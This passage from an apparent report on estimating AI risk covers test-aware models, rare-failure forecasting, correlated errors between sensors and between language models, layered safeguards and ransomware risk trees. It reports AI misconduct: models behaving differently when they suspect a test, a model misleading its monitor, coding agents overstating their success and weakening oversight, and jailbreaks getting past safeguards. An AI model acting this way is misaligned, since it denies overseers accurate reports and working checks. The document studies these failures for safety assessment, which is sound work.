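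Changing the clues that suggest a test while keeping the task fixed, as AISI did when it described the target as real, gives better evidence than comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. That comparison misses any model that recognises a test without saying so. The recognised tests may also be cruder than the others, so the two sets of runs may differ in more than recognition. Another approach is to build tests from records of real work, which leaves fewer clues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes deployment simulation among its methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

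A test that finds no bad behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage. Models that would never sabotage research would produce this result, but so would models that would sabotage it only when they thought nobody was testing them.

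There is no standard correction for this, partly because the error can go either way. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate its failure rate in ordinary use. But Mythos 5 used its belief that it was in a simulation as a reason to go ahead, so for some models a test could overstate that rate.

### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training directly on similar cases improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although these training cases looked quite different from the test. Documents about how Claude should act and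 stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

Two models could therefore have the same excellent score and very different failure rates in use. To tell them apart, an analyst who has only the score would need to know what each model was trained on, which developers rarely disclose in full. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes this complaint about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, saying it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

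BMW's precaution of keeping test data away from developers would help here but is harder to maintain. Once somebody publishes a test, copies and discussions of it can end up in the web text used to train later models. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes a private test can also over-fit to that test without training on its questions, much as the engineers did by keeping the best of 20 detectors.

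The simplest safeguard is to have someone else write a new test of the same behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs on the familiar test and 3% on the new one, the analyst should enter a figure near 3%. However, the new test becomes familiar too once the developer uses it to guide training.

### From thousands of queries to billions

Even a representative test that no model recognises as a test may be too small to reveal rare failures. If a tester runs 3,000 queries without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a service handling 2.5 billion messages a day would have 2.5 million failures daily.

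In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic propose a way to get more information out of a small test. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of only counting failures. If the behaviour is producing one particular text, they can multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word fragment, which can reveal a chance of one in a billion without a billion attempts. If the behaviour can take many forms, they have to sample many answers to each query and judge them.

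The method then extrapolates from the queries with the highest probabilities. It converts each probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores,

ln(share of queries with a score above s) = a × s + b

where a is negative. Plotted on a graph, this is a straight line. The researchers fit it to the highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where the share is one in n, which gives the likely score of the worst query among n.

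If the worst query's chance is written as one in 10^k, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides k by the same factor. For example, if the worst query among 100 has a chance of one in a billion and the worst among 1,000 has a chance of one in a million, k has fallen from 9 to 6, a factor of 1.5. The forecast then continues as follows.

| Number of queries | k | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
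|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who ran the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. Under the same forecast, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is roughly one in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. It gave useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they used to fit the line, and most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk, which is good for so small a sample. But a day's traffic of 2.5 billion queries is 2.5 million times as large as a test of 1,000. Small errors in the slope also matter. If the factor in the table were 1.4 or 1.6 instead of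 1.5, the forecast for a million queries would be one in 154 or one in 29.

The method also assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones. Suppose one real query in 100,000 belongs to an unusual type that nearly always triggers the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, and the fitted line would then describe only the ordinary queries. A million real queries, however, would include about ten of the unusual type. Attackers cause the same problem deliberately by searching for queries that a random sample would almost never contain. And if the model behaves differently on test queries than on real ones, even a precise extrapolation will describe the wrong behaviour.

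### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer combines such evidence. It claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way the current models were trained, and alignment test results. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

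METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

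The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but the reviewers say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

In a risk tree, their judgement would apply to two separate factors:

probability of catastrophe = probability that a model attempts it × probability that the attempt succeeds

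The tests were meant to show that the first factor is small. According to METR, most of the reassurance comes from the second factor, which would keep the product low even if the first were close to 1. Such an estimate goes out of date quickly because the second factor rises as models become more capable.

### Counting failures in real use

An alternative to testing is to count failures in real use. Real use has the right mix of inputs by definition, and it gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. For frequent failures that do limited damage, these counts are probably the best evidence available.

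*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied the idea to about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It used a language model to check whether the agents overstated their success or weakened review or monitoring without permission. The model rated a case severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code to the live version of a product.

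| Source of sessions | Severe weakening of oversight | Severe overstatement of success |
|---|---|---|
| Public SWE-chat dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Zhang's own organisation, Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Given the sample sizes, the 1.9% could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 2.3%, leaving aside the judge's own errors. The difference between the rows is much larger than that range. A company that used the public figure for its own agents could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so it should monitor them. Zhang also warns against using the data to rank models, because different models worked on different, non-random sets of tasks.

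Monitoring works much less well for rare and severe harms, because somebody has to suffer the harm before anyone can count it. Cars already have this problem. In BMW's example, human drivers cause 10 deaths in a billion hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a system does better, a manufacturer would need 300 million hours without a death. If 100,000 cars each used the system for 200 hours a year, that would take 15 years.

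A popular language model accumulates exposure much faster. At ChatGPT's volume, a harm that occurred once in a billion messages would happen two or three times a day. If each case were minor and visible, the developer could measure the rate within weeks. But if a single case could kill thousands of people, the developer needs an estimate before the first one. A clean record is also weak evidence here, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other evidence should give only even odds that a year without a catastrophe will be followed by a second year without one. The developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

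The developer can instead count precursors, as BMW's team does with controlled stops. For an agent, a precursor might be an attempt to reach a forbidden system that a firewall blocked. The rate of harm is then

precursors per day × probability that a precursor leads to harm

The first number is easy to get if the firewall keeps a log. The second can only be guessed until some precursors have led to harm, and it may differ widely between kinds of precursor.

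Some precursors leave less clear traces. Reviewers often have to find them in long transcripts, and sometimes miss them. Anthropic's first search for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Finding precursors may also be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

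If agents conceal some of their failures, the failure count will be least accurate for the concealed ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of ordinary failures but only 10% of concealed ones. Out of 100 concealed failures, it would flag 10, and an analyst who assumed the 90% catch rate applied would estimate a total of about 11.

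## Independence between components and safeguards

If a failure is too rare to measure directly, engineers can build a system that fails only when several components fail together, then test each component separately and multiply their failure probabilities. This can require far less testing, but it works only if the failures are independent.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safe enough. The calculation for the most favourable case is as follows.

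1. Human drivers in Germany cause about one death per 250 million kilometres.
2. The car should be ten times safer, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk. That allows one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres.
3. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 15 billion kilometres without such a failure.
4. At one image every 10 metres, that is 1.5 trillion images.

Labelling the images at five minutes each and the German minimum wage would cost over €1 trillion, about a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. The least favourable assumptions require about 15,000 times as many images.

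Suppose the car has two independent channels, either of which can detect a road user on its own. Each channel may then fail as often as once in 71,000 kilometres, because 71,000 × 71,000 is about 5 billion. Showing that both channels meet this limit takes about 52 million images, which would cost around €40 million to label.

The exact saving depends on the unit of exposure. This calculation treats each kilometre as one trial, so the two channels count as failing together if both fail anywhere in the same kilometre. If each image were a trial instead, the 52 million would shrink to about 5 million.

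Weast makes a similar calculation with hours. If a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel each fail once in 10,000 hours, Weast multiplies the two and concludes that they fail together once in 100 million hours. But two hourly rates multiplied together do not give an hourly rate. The rate of joint failure also depends on how long each failure lasts:

joint failures per hour = 2 × (failures per hour)² × duration in hours

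If each failure lasted one second, independent channels would fail together only once in 180 billion hours. Weast's figure is therefore conservative if the channels are independent, but Weast assumes independence without measuring it.

### Three sensors and a vote

In BMW's three-sensor vote, the car brakes if at least two sensors detect an obstacle. A single sensor's miss can't stop the car from braking, and a single phantom can't make it brake. In the example where the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, the engineers estimate failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

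p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The last term corrects for overcounting, because each of the first three terms includes the case where all three sensors miss. The result is 0.000011, or about one failure in 91,000 encounters.

Werling and colleagues calculate that testing only the finished system would have required about 100,000 successful stops to reach this figure, instead of 1,000 encounters. The hundredfold reduction comes from assuming that camera, lidar and radar are independent, which they justify in this first analysis by the sensors' different physics.

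Even with that assumption, the vote would fall short of the requirement in BMW's example for a partly blocked lane, which is at most one failure in 2 million encounters. Three equally good sensors would meet it if each failed no more than about once in 2,450 encounters, a rate that could be checked on a test track.

### What a small correlation does

For two channels that each fail with probability p, the correlation between their failures is

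ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) ÷ (p × (1 − p))

It is 0 if the channels are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

since 1 − p is close to 1 when failures are rare. Dividing by p gives the probability that the second channel fails when the first has failed, which is about ρ + p. For rare failures, the correlation is therefore nearly the same thing as the second channel's chance of failing just when the car needs it.

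The table shows the effect when each channel fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Correlation | Both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times as often |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,670 | 600 times as often |

Here, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the failure probability elevenfold. At a correlation of 0.6, the second channel compensates for only 40% of the first channel's failures.

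A correlation of 0.01 would raise the joint failure rate in Weast's hourly figures from one in 100 million hours to one in a million, ten times the target rate. The same correlation between every pair of sensors in BMW's vote would make the vote three to six times as likely to fail, depending on how often all three sensors fail at once.

Dependence matters much less when it affects only a minor route to the harm. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car whose driving software may fail more often after perception has detected a hazard late. In one set of experiments, that failure rate was up to 1,000 times as high as after a timely detection. The probability of an accident hardly changed, because late detections were rare and most accidents followed timely ones. The failure rates were assumed, but the same would hold in any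 tree where the dependent branch contributes little to the total risk.

### Correlations between image networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small neural networks. The networks either recognised handwritten letters or sorted small photographs into ten categories of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks in each pair shared training images, a design and a method of choosing starting values.

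| | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation somewhat, but changing their design or starting values made almost no difference. The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. For the quarter of images with the least uncertainty, it was at least 0.94 in every set-up, so a second network would have caught hardly any of the confident mistakes.

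Adding more networks did not solve the problem. In a group of five, each network misread about 8% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have misread the same letter about three times in a million, but they did so 4% of the time.

The researchers also tried penalising pairs of networks during training for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy on letters from 91% to 72%. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, the experiment most like a car with several sensors, worked better. The correlation was about 0.25, low enough for a second channel to cut rare failures roughly fourfold.

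These were toy problems with high error rates, and some handwritten letters may be illegible. Radar and cameras also differ more than two views of the same digit do. The correlations therefore can't go into a fault tree for a car, but they are good evidence that separately trained networks are not independent by default.

### Why low correlation is hard to prove

An engineer could try to measure the correlation between a car's channels and show that it is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues prove that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

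Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the target is one joint failure in a million. To get near the target, the correlation has to be no more than about 0.001. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N demands has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √N, so 95% confidence requires

1.96 ÷ √N ≤ 0.001

which gives N = 3.8 million. Testing the two channels as one system would take 3 million demands without a failure. Both numbers grow in the same way as the target gets stricter.

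This happens because the evidence for a correlation consists of joint failures, which are the same events that a direct test has to detect. Engineers also cannot save labelling work by checking only the images on which the channels disagree, because when both channels miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree that nobody is there.

The proof covers only statistical evidence. Engineers can also use what they know about how the components work, especially what could make them fail together.

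### Rain and other shared causes

Two components can fail together without affecting each other. Suppose two sensors each miss one obstacle in ten in heavy rain and none in dry weather, and one encounter in 100 happens in heavy rain. Each sensor then has an overall failure probability of 0.001. Even if they fail independently of each other during rain, the probability that both fail is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

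or 100 times the product of their overall probabilities. The correlation of about 0.1 comes entirely from the rain, which engineers call a common cause.

An analyst who knows about the rain can still multiply, but separately for each kind of weather. BMW's Bayesian network does this for many conditions at once. Werling and colleagues give several examples of causes that it has to represent:

- Radar and lidar software can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background.
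- Rain makes the sensors detect obstacles later and also makes the road slippery, so the car needs more room to stop just when it has less.
- If the steering control fails on a slippery road, the car may not be able to brake to a safe stop either, because the same surface affects both.

The engineers keep a condition in the model if it affects more than one sensor, even if its effect on each is weak. To make shared failures less likely, they train the three sensor channels on separate data and check the development tools for errors that could affect all three. They can also remove rain as a common cause by restricting the operating domain to dry weather, provided the car detects when it starts to rain.

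For obstacles that a sensor misses completely, the engineers can split the test results by common cause and estimate a failure probability for each part, but this quickly leaves few test runs in each part. If only 10 of 1,000 test runs took place in rain and no sensor failed in them, BMW's formula still gives each sensor a failure probability of 1 in 12 in rain. With rain in 1% of encounters, rain alone would then make the vote fail in about 0.0002 of all encounters, 18 times the original estimate. The engineers would have to run more tests in rain to lower this estimate.

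A simpler method from reliability engineering, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures disables the others too. That share plays nearly the same role as ρ. Werling and colleagues mention this model but note that the share is hard to estimate from rare failures. Their own approach does not need that estimate, but it covers only the common causes the engineers have identified.

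### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two language models that work on the same request usually receive the same text, so anything misleading in it is a common cause that can make both fail. They may also have learned the same errors from overlapping training data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Matching errors are especially bad for a system that raises an alarm when two models disagree, because the system misses them.

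Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that similarity rose with capability among 130 models, comparing each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Their similarity measure is zero if two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

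Better models can still make a safer pair when their errors are more correlated, but the second model adds less protection. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are then wrong on 8.8% of questions, so the second model shares 44% of the first one's errors. If their successors are each wrong on 5% of questions, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%, but the second model shares 62% of the first one's errors.

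Spiro (2026) found a much higher correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Removing the questions whose answers had probably leaked into the models' training data did not lower it. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, the three models would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

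That figure probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0 and is the same for every forecaster. If two people each picked a random number between 30% and 70% for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, even though they shared no mistaken belief. Some of the models' errors were avoidable, since the human forecasters did much better as a group on the same questions, but the correlation can't be used to work out how many.

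### When a vote loses to its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

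Correlated errors, which the researchers blame for the vote's poor result, explain only part of it. The vote also counted every model equally, including the weakest, which scored 57.7%. It still did better than the average model, which scored about 75%. But if 15 models of this quality had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

An AND gate would have been even further off. Multiplying the 15 error rates gives a probability of about one in 3 billion that every model misses the same question, but all of them missed 5 of the 305. One of those questions referred to a document that the models hadn't received, and the researchers classified others as ambiguous or as depending on contested legal doctrine. The common cause was in the questions, so adding a sixteenth model would probably not have helped.

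Adding members to a committee cannot remove all of its error when the members' errors are positively correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows this using votes from 28 language models on four tasks. If all the votes come from one model answering repeatedly, the vote ends up right on the questions where the model's most common answer is correct and wrong on the rest, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026).

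Voting can still work well when there are many different ways to be wrong. If a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the correct answer will usually get the most votes. Voting helps less when wrong answers coincide, as with the 87% agreement on wrong options in the Colombian test.

The make-up of a committee matters too. In a study of committees of models that process both images and text, *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of closely related models may cast many votes but be worth only about one independent vote. Choosing models from different companies is therefore sensible, but Kim and Goel's results suggest that it won't make them independent. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company, though two accurate models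 will also match simply because both are right.

### Layers of safeguards

Companies often put several safeguards around a language model, such as a filter on requests, training to refuse and a filter on answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which multiplies the layers' miss rates to get the probability that an attack gets through, and stresses that the layers must fail independently for this to hold. Four layers that each miss one attack in ten would together let through one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten, the same as a single layer, if they all missed the same attacks.

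*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks and found that they were not independent. Some harmful requests were easier to get through than others whichever safeguard was in place, and this accounted for 71% or 83% of the association between pairs of safeguards, depending on the statistical method. Two runs of the same attack on a model without safeguards had a correlation of 0.62 across requests, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation.

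The difficulty of a request is thus a common cause, like rain. An analyst could estimate miss rates separately for easy and hard requests, but attackers will concentrate on whatever gets through. According to the paper, neither of its measures of overlap predicts what an attacker can achieve against the complete set of safeguards.

A safeguard can look useful without doing anything. Four of the seven safeguards returned the underlying model's own response to nearly every adversarial prompt. If that model refuses 90% of attacks, such a safeguard will appear to block about 90% too, and an analyst who multiplied the model's miss rate by the safeguard's would count the same refusals twice. The analyst can detect this by testing the unprotected model on the same prompts.

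The measurements are informative only when safeguards sometimes fail. On a model that refused more reliably, too few attacks succeeded to give a precise estimate. As a system gets safer, it becomes harder to show why it is safe, a difficulty that Gottschalk and colleagues also describe for cars.

### A person, a permission or a second model

A company that wants a second line of defence can choose one that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the language model. The main options are a human reviewer, an access permission enforced by ordinary software, and another model.

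An access permission probably comes closest to independence. If code blocks every refund above €50, it doesn't matter how persuasive the customer's message was, because the code never reads it. The nearest parallel in BMW's system is the software that counts the three sensors' votes, which Werling and colleagues assume works as specified because it is so simple. Published measurements for permissions seem to be lacking, and three things could still link a permission's failures to the model's:

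- One mistake can affect both. In Anthropic's 2026 hacking tests, the misconfiguration that left the internet connection open also made the models' instructions false.
- An agent can keep trying, so even a small chance of getting past a barrier on each attempt adds up over a long task.
- An agent that administers a company's systems may be able to change the permission itself.

A human reviewer has a different background from the model but often looks at the same evidence. Models also learn from human writing, so a reviewer may find a model's errors plausible. Spiro offers a little evidence for this. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases across five subject areas correlated with the models' biases at 0.87. But with only five areas, the result could be due to chance (p = 0.053), and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

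The tree should use the probability that the reviewing doctor misses an error the model has made. If the hospital measures this with planted errors, they should resemble the model's own. Suppose a doctor misses 1% of absurd doses and 50% of plausible ones. If half the planted errors are absurd and half are plausible, the doctor will miss about 26% of them. If 90% of the model's own errors are plausible, the doctor will miss about 45% of the model's errors.

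A second language model is usually the cheapest option and the least independent. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. In a study by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

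The first model's output can also mislead the second directly. For example, Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated misled Anthropic's monitor. Hiding the first model's reasoning from a monitor removes one common cause of failure, but it also removes evidence that might expose a deliberate attack.

A company can measure a second model's value without proving that it is independent. It collects the first model's known failures, gives them to the second model and counts how many the second model accepts. If the second model accepts 90 out of 200, the conditional probability at the AND gate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 52%, even if that model rarely errs on ordinary answers. This takes far less data than showing that the correlation is close to zero. But the sample includes only failures the company has found, so it leaves out those that both models and the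 human reviewers missed.

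## Published attempts to quantify risk trees for language-model systems

Most published quantitative risk trees for language models concern misuse, in which somebody uses a model to harm other people. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

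Each of the nine models ends in a sum of money instead of a yes-or-no top event:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The tree is in the third factor, which breaks an attack into steps that must all succeed.

### Ransomware without AI

The cyber paper works through one scenario in full. A criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The analysts begin with a baseline, the damage such groups would do if AI gave them no real help.

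The estimate of the number of attackers starts with about 700 "affiliates", who rent ransomware from its developers and carry out the attacks. Multiplying this by the estimated shares that work in ten-person groups, attack companies of this size, both copy and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws leaves about 10 groups (range 1 to 40). Each group makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

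The steps of an attempt come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

| Step | Most likely probability of success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through a software flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% | 75–95% |
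| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the company's files | 80% | 60–90% |

Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous step, so the analysts can multiply the probabilities without assuming that the steps are independent. The product is 6.4%. Changing only the second step's probability to the low or high end of its range would give 2.6% or 11.5%.

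Like a fault tree for a car, this tree has no partial outcomes. An attack counts as a failure if the group copies the data but doesn't encrypt the originals, even though the group could still demand money to keep the data private.

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the rest is an average ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

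10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

Murray and colleagues compare their model's estimate with real ransom payments. In the model, the ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. The actual total in 2024 was $813 million. This result is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage. The comparison also can't detect errors that cancel, such as estimating too many attempts and too low a chance of success.

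The number of attempts is a weak point because there are almost no records of failed attacks, so the analysts work back from successes. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had about three victims a year per affiliate. The paper defines an affiliate as a whole group, but in this calculation it treats an affiliate as one person and multiplies by ten, which gives 350 attempts per group per year. Without that multiplication, the figure would be about 35, well below the paper's range. The worldwide ransom total would then be only about $105 million, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth. Two convicted affiliates each carried out four to six successful attacks a year, which also supports the higher figure.

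### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

No data connect an AI system's score on a hacking test with the success rate of ransomware groups that use it. The analysts therefore asked experts to estimate the connection, a method called expert elicitation that the nuclear industry uses for events too rare to have a useful record.

The scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. The analysts tie each factor in the model to one benchmark, though some pairings are loose. For example, they say the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark, but they tie it to Cybench because some Cybench exercises involve cryptography.

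Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They assumed that a given task was the hardest an AI system could solve, then estimated each factor for criminals with full access to that system. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After discussing their answers in a workshop, they estimated everything again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates per round.

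To use these estimates for a real system, the analysts have to convert its score into a "hardest task". The best result they had for BountyBench came from an OpenAI coding agent that solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treat the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones, so an estimate based on this conversion may be fairly inaccurate for the agent.

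The experts identified limits that a hacking benchmark can't measure. Some expected AI to bring in new ransomware groups. Others thought the hardest barrier was getting accepted as an affiliate, rather than anything technical. LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from applicants.

Some experts also seem to have been careless. One seems to have overlooked the baseline, giving a figure for AI-assisted attackers three times lower. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder.

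Experts who know they are far from the group's view should give wider ranges. Some did, but others hardly adjusted. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

Expert review of the baseline figures did better in a small test. Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is decent evidence that the reviewer would notice a badly wrong figure, but the test covered only one person and a handful of numbers.

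### Damage estimates with AI

Human estimates would have taken too long for the other eight scenarios, so the analysts had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists. For comparison, they ran the ransomware scenario with both human and simulated specialists. They fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and drew 100,000 sets of values. The table gives the simulated specialists' results for ransomware, with the most common value across these draws followed by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

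| | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
| Total damage per year | $103m ($9m–$1,749m) | $196m ($30m–$2,910m) |

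Models have improved considerably since October 2025, so the right-hand column may now be the more relevant one.

The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million measure different things, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor. The $103 million is the most common result of a simulation, and the average result is much higher because the distribution has a long right tail. Comparing averages, the paper finds that AI increased the damage in this scenario.

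The size of the increase is very uncertain. The 95th percentile in the left-hand column is about 200 times the 5th, while the most common value less than doubles between the two columns. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The ranges cover only uncertainty about average yearly damage, not how much worse than average a single year could be. Murray and colleagues accept that rare, enormous attacks need a separate model.

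The human experts expected AI to add much more damage than the simulated specialists did, in some cases over ten times as much. The simulated specialists' probabilities were close to the human experts', differing by 6% on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because both groups started from the same baseline and a probability of 60% or 70% can't rise very far. For some factors, the simulated specialists also expected a more capable AI to help attackers less, which makes little sense.

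This matters for the eight scenarios that rely on simulated specialists alone. Across all nine scenarios, current AI increased the estimated damage in seven and reduced it in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The estimates fell in those two partly because the simulated specialists thought AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, and partly because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off its long upper tail and lowered the average. That second part of the drop is an artefact of how the model expressed its uncertainty, not evidence that AI makes these attacks less damaging.

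Five personas played by one model are also a poor substitute for five people, for the same reason that repeated votes from one model add little. Jackson and colleagues raise the further concern that a language model would be estimating the danger of systems like itself. As models get better at detecting evaluations, their estimates could become biased.

### Costs, bands and thresholds

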